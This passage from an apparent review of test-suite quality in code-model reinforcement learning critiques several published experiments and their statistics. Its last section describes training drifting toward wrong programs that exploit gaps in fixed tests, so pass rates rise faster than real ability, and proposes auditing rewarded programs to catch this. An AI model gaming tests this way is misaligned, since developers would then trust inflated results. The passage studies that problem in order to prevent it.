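Wang and colleagues trained their model on worked examples and then used reinforcement learning. They averaged scores over 15 answers per problem to reduce noise. Scores rose from 95.8% to 96.5% on easy problems, from 78.6% to 81.2% on medium ones and from 32.9% to 34.0% on hard ones.

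It is unclear which problems each run used. The team reports that the two datasets had identical problems in this experiment, but also that it trained on the original CodeContests and on a filtered part of CodeContests+ that kept only problems with both TPR and TNR of at least 90%. If the filter applied to only one run, the filter alone could explain some of the gain, because a model can learn almost nothing from problems whose tests reject nearly every correct program. If it applied to both, the selection favored CodeContests+, because the team had chosen problems on which that dataset's tests worked well.

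He and colleagues trained a model on about 5,000 problems that appear in both TACO and HardTests, using the same training setup for each run. Before training, the model solved 38.5% of the 105 test problems in one attempt. Training with TACO's tests lowered that to 37.0%, and training with HardTests raised it to 39.4%. With ten attempts per problem, the model trained with TACO's tests solved 57.1% and the one trained with HardTests solved 64.8%, a difference of eight problems.

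This comparison is well controlled but small. The team picked each run's best version from the first 100 training steps by its reward on validation problems. They take the higher rewards in the HardTests run as a sign of better tests, but if each run used its own tests for validation, the rewards could also differ because TACO's tests reject more correct programs.

In a second experiment, He and colleagues asked whether it matters which of a model's own solutions it learns from. They took 4,989 problems on which Qwen3-4B had produced both passing and failing programs, and trained three copies of the model on one solution per problem:

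| Training solutions | Solved in one attempt | Solved in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Failing solutions | 34.0% | 54.9% |
| Random solutions | 32.8% | 57.1% |
| Passing solutions | 36.0% | 60.0% |

All three copies got worse at solving problems in one attempt. The copy trained on passing solutions declined the least, and it improved when given ten attempts. The copy trained on random solutions did worse in the first column than the one trained on failing solutions, which is hard to explain except as noise. No copy was trained on solutions that passed a weaker suite, so the experiment can't show how much test quality mattered.

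Shi and colleagues trained only on Codeforces problems and tested only on AtCoder ones, so the model couldn't gain by memorizing problems. Their percentages match whole numbers of problems in groups of 67, 68 and 152, which makes the results easier to judge:

| Training | Easy (67) | Medium (68) | Hard (152) | Total (287) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 43 | 18 | 122 |
| CodeContests+ | 63 | 40 | 23 | 126 |
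| CodeContests+ with CodeHacker's tests | 63 | 45 | 26 | 134 |

With the added tests, the model solved eight more problems in one attempt and six more in five attempts. The scores are whole numbers, which suggests that each comes from a single attempt per problem, and chance could easily shift such a score by several problems. Chance may explain why training on CodeContests+ apparently made the model worse on medium problems.

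The new inputs more likely helped by reducing how many rewards went to wrong programs than by giving the model the "dense reward signals" that Shi and colleagues describe. In their setup, a program earns 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise, so extra tests can only make rewards rarer.

Cai and colleagues also report a gain of 9.52% on LiveCodeBench for Qwen2.5-7B. That figure appears to compare the model before and after training. If so, it includes the whole gain from training and doesn't isolate the effect of better tests.

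These results make it likely that better tests help, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Repeating each run on the same problems with several random seeds would remove much of that uncertainty.

### Fitting the suite to errors already found

A repaired test suite can still accept wrong programs that closely resemble the ones that led to its repair. On the haiku task, the input 5 4 8 exposes a program that only checks whether the numbers sum to 17, but not one that also checks whether one of them is 7.

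Adding several inputs of the same kind makes the test suite more likely to catch other wrong programs. Of the 72 inputs that expose the first program, 21 contain a 7 and also expose the second. One of the 72 chosen at random has a 29% chance of exposing both programs, and ten different ones have a 98% chance of including at least one that does. If a generator produced the counterexample, the auditor can easily add more of its outputs after running the validator and the references on them.

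Training makes the problem worse because the model keeps writing new programs against the same tests. Any kind of mistake the suite misses continues to earn rewards, so it can become more common without anyone intending to exploit it. The measured pass rate then rises faster than the model's real ability.

Wang and colleagues publish their generators along with the finished tests, so developers can produce new inputs. New inputs make it harder for a model to benefit from a gap in one fixed set, but the same generator may never produce the kind of input needed to expose a new mistake. Developers should therefore audit a sample of the programs that earned rewards late in training, preferably with a search method that was not used to build the suite. If the share of wrong programs in that sample is rising, the suite needs another repair.
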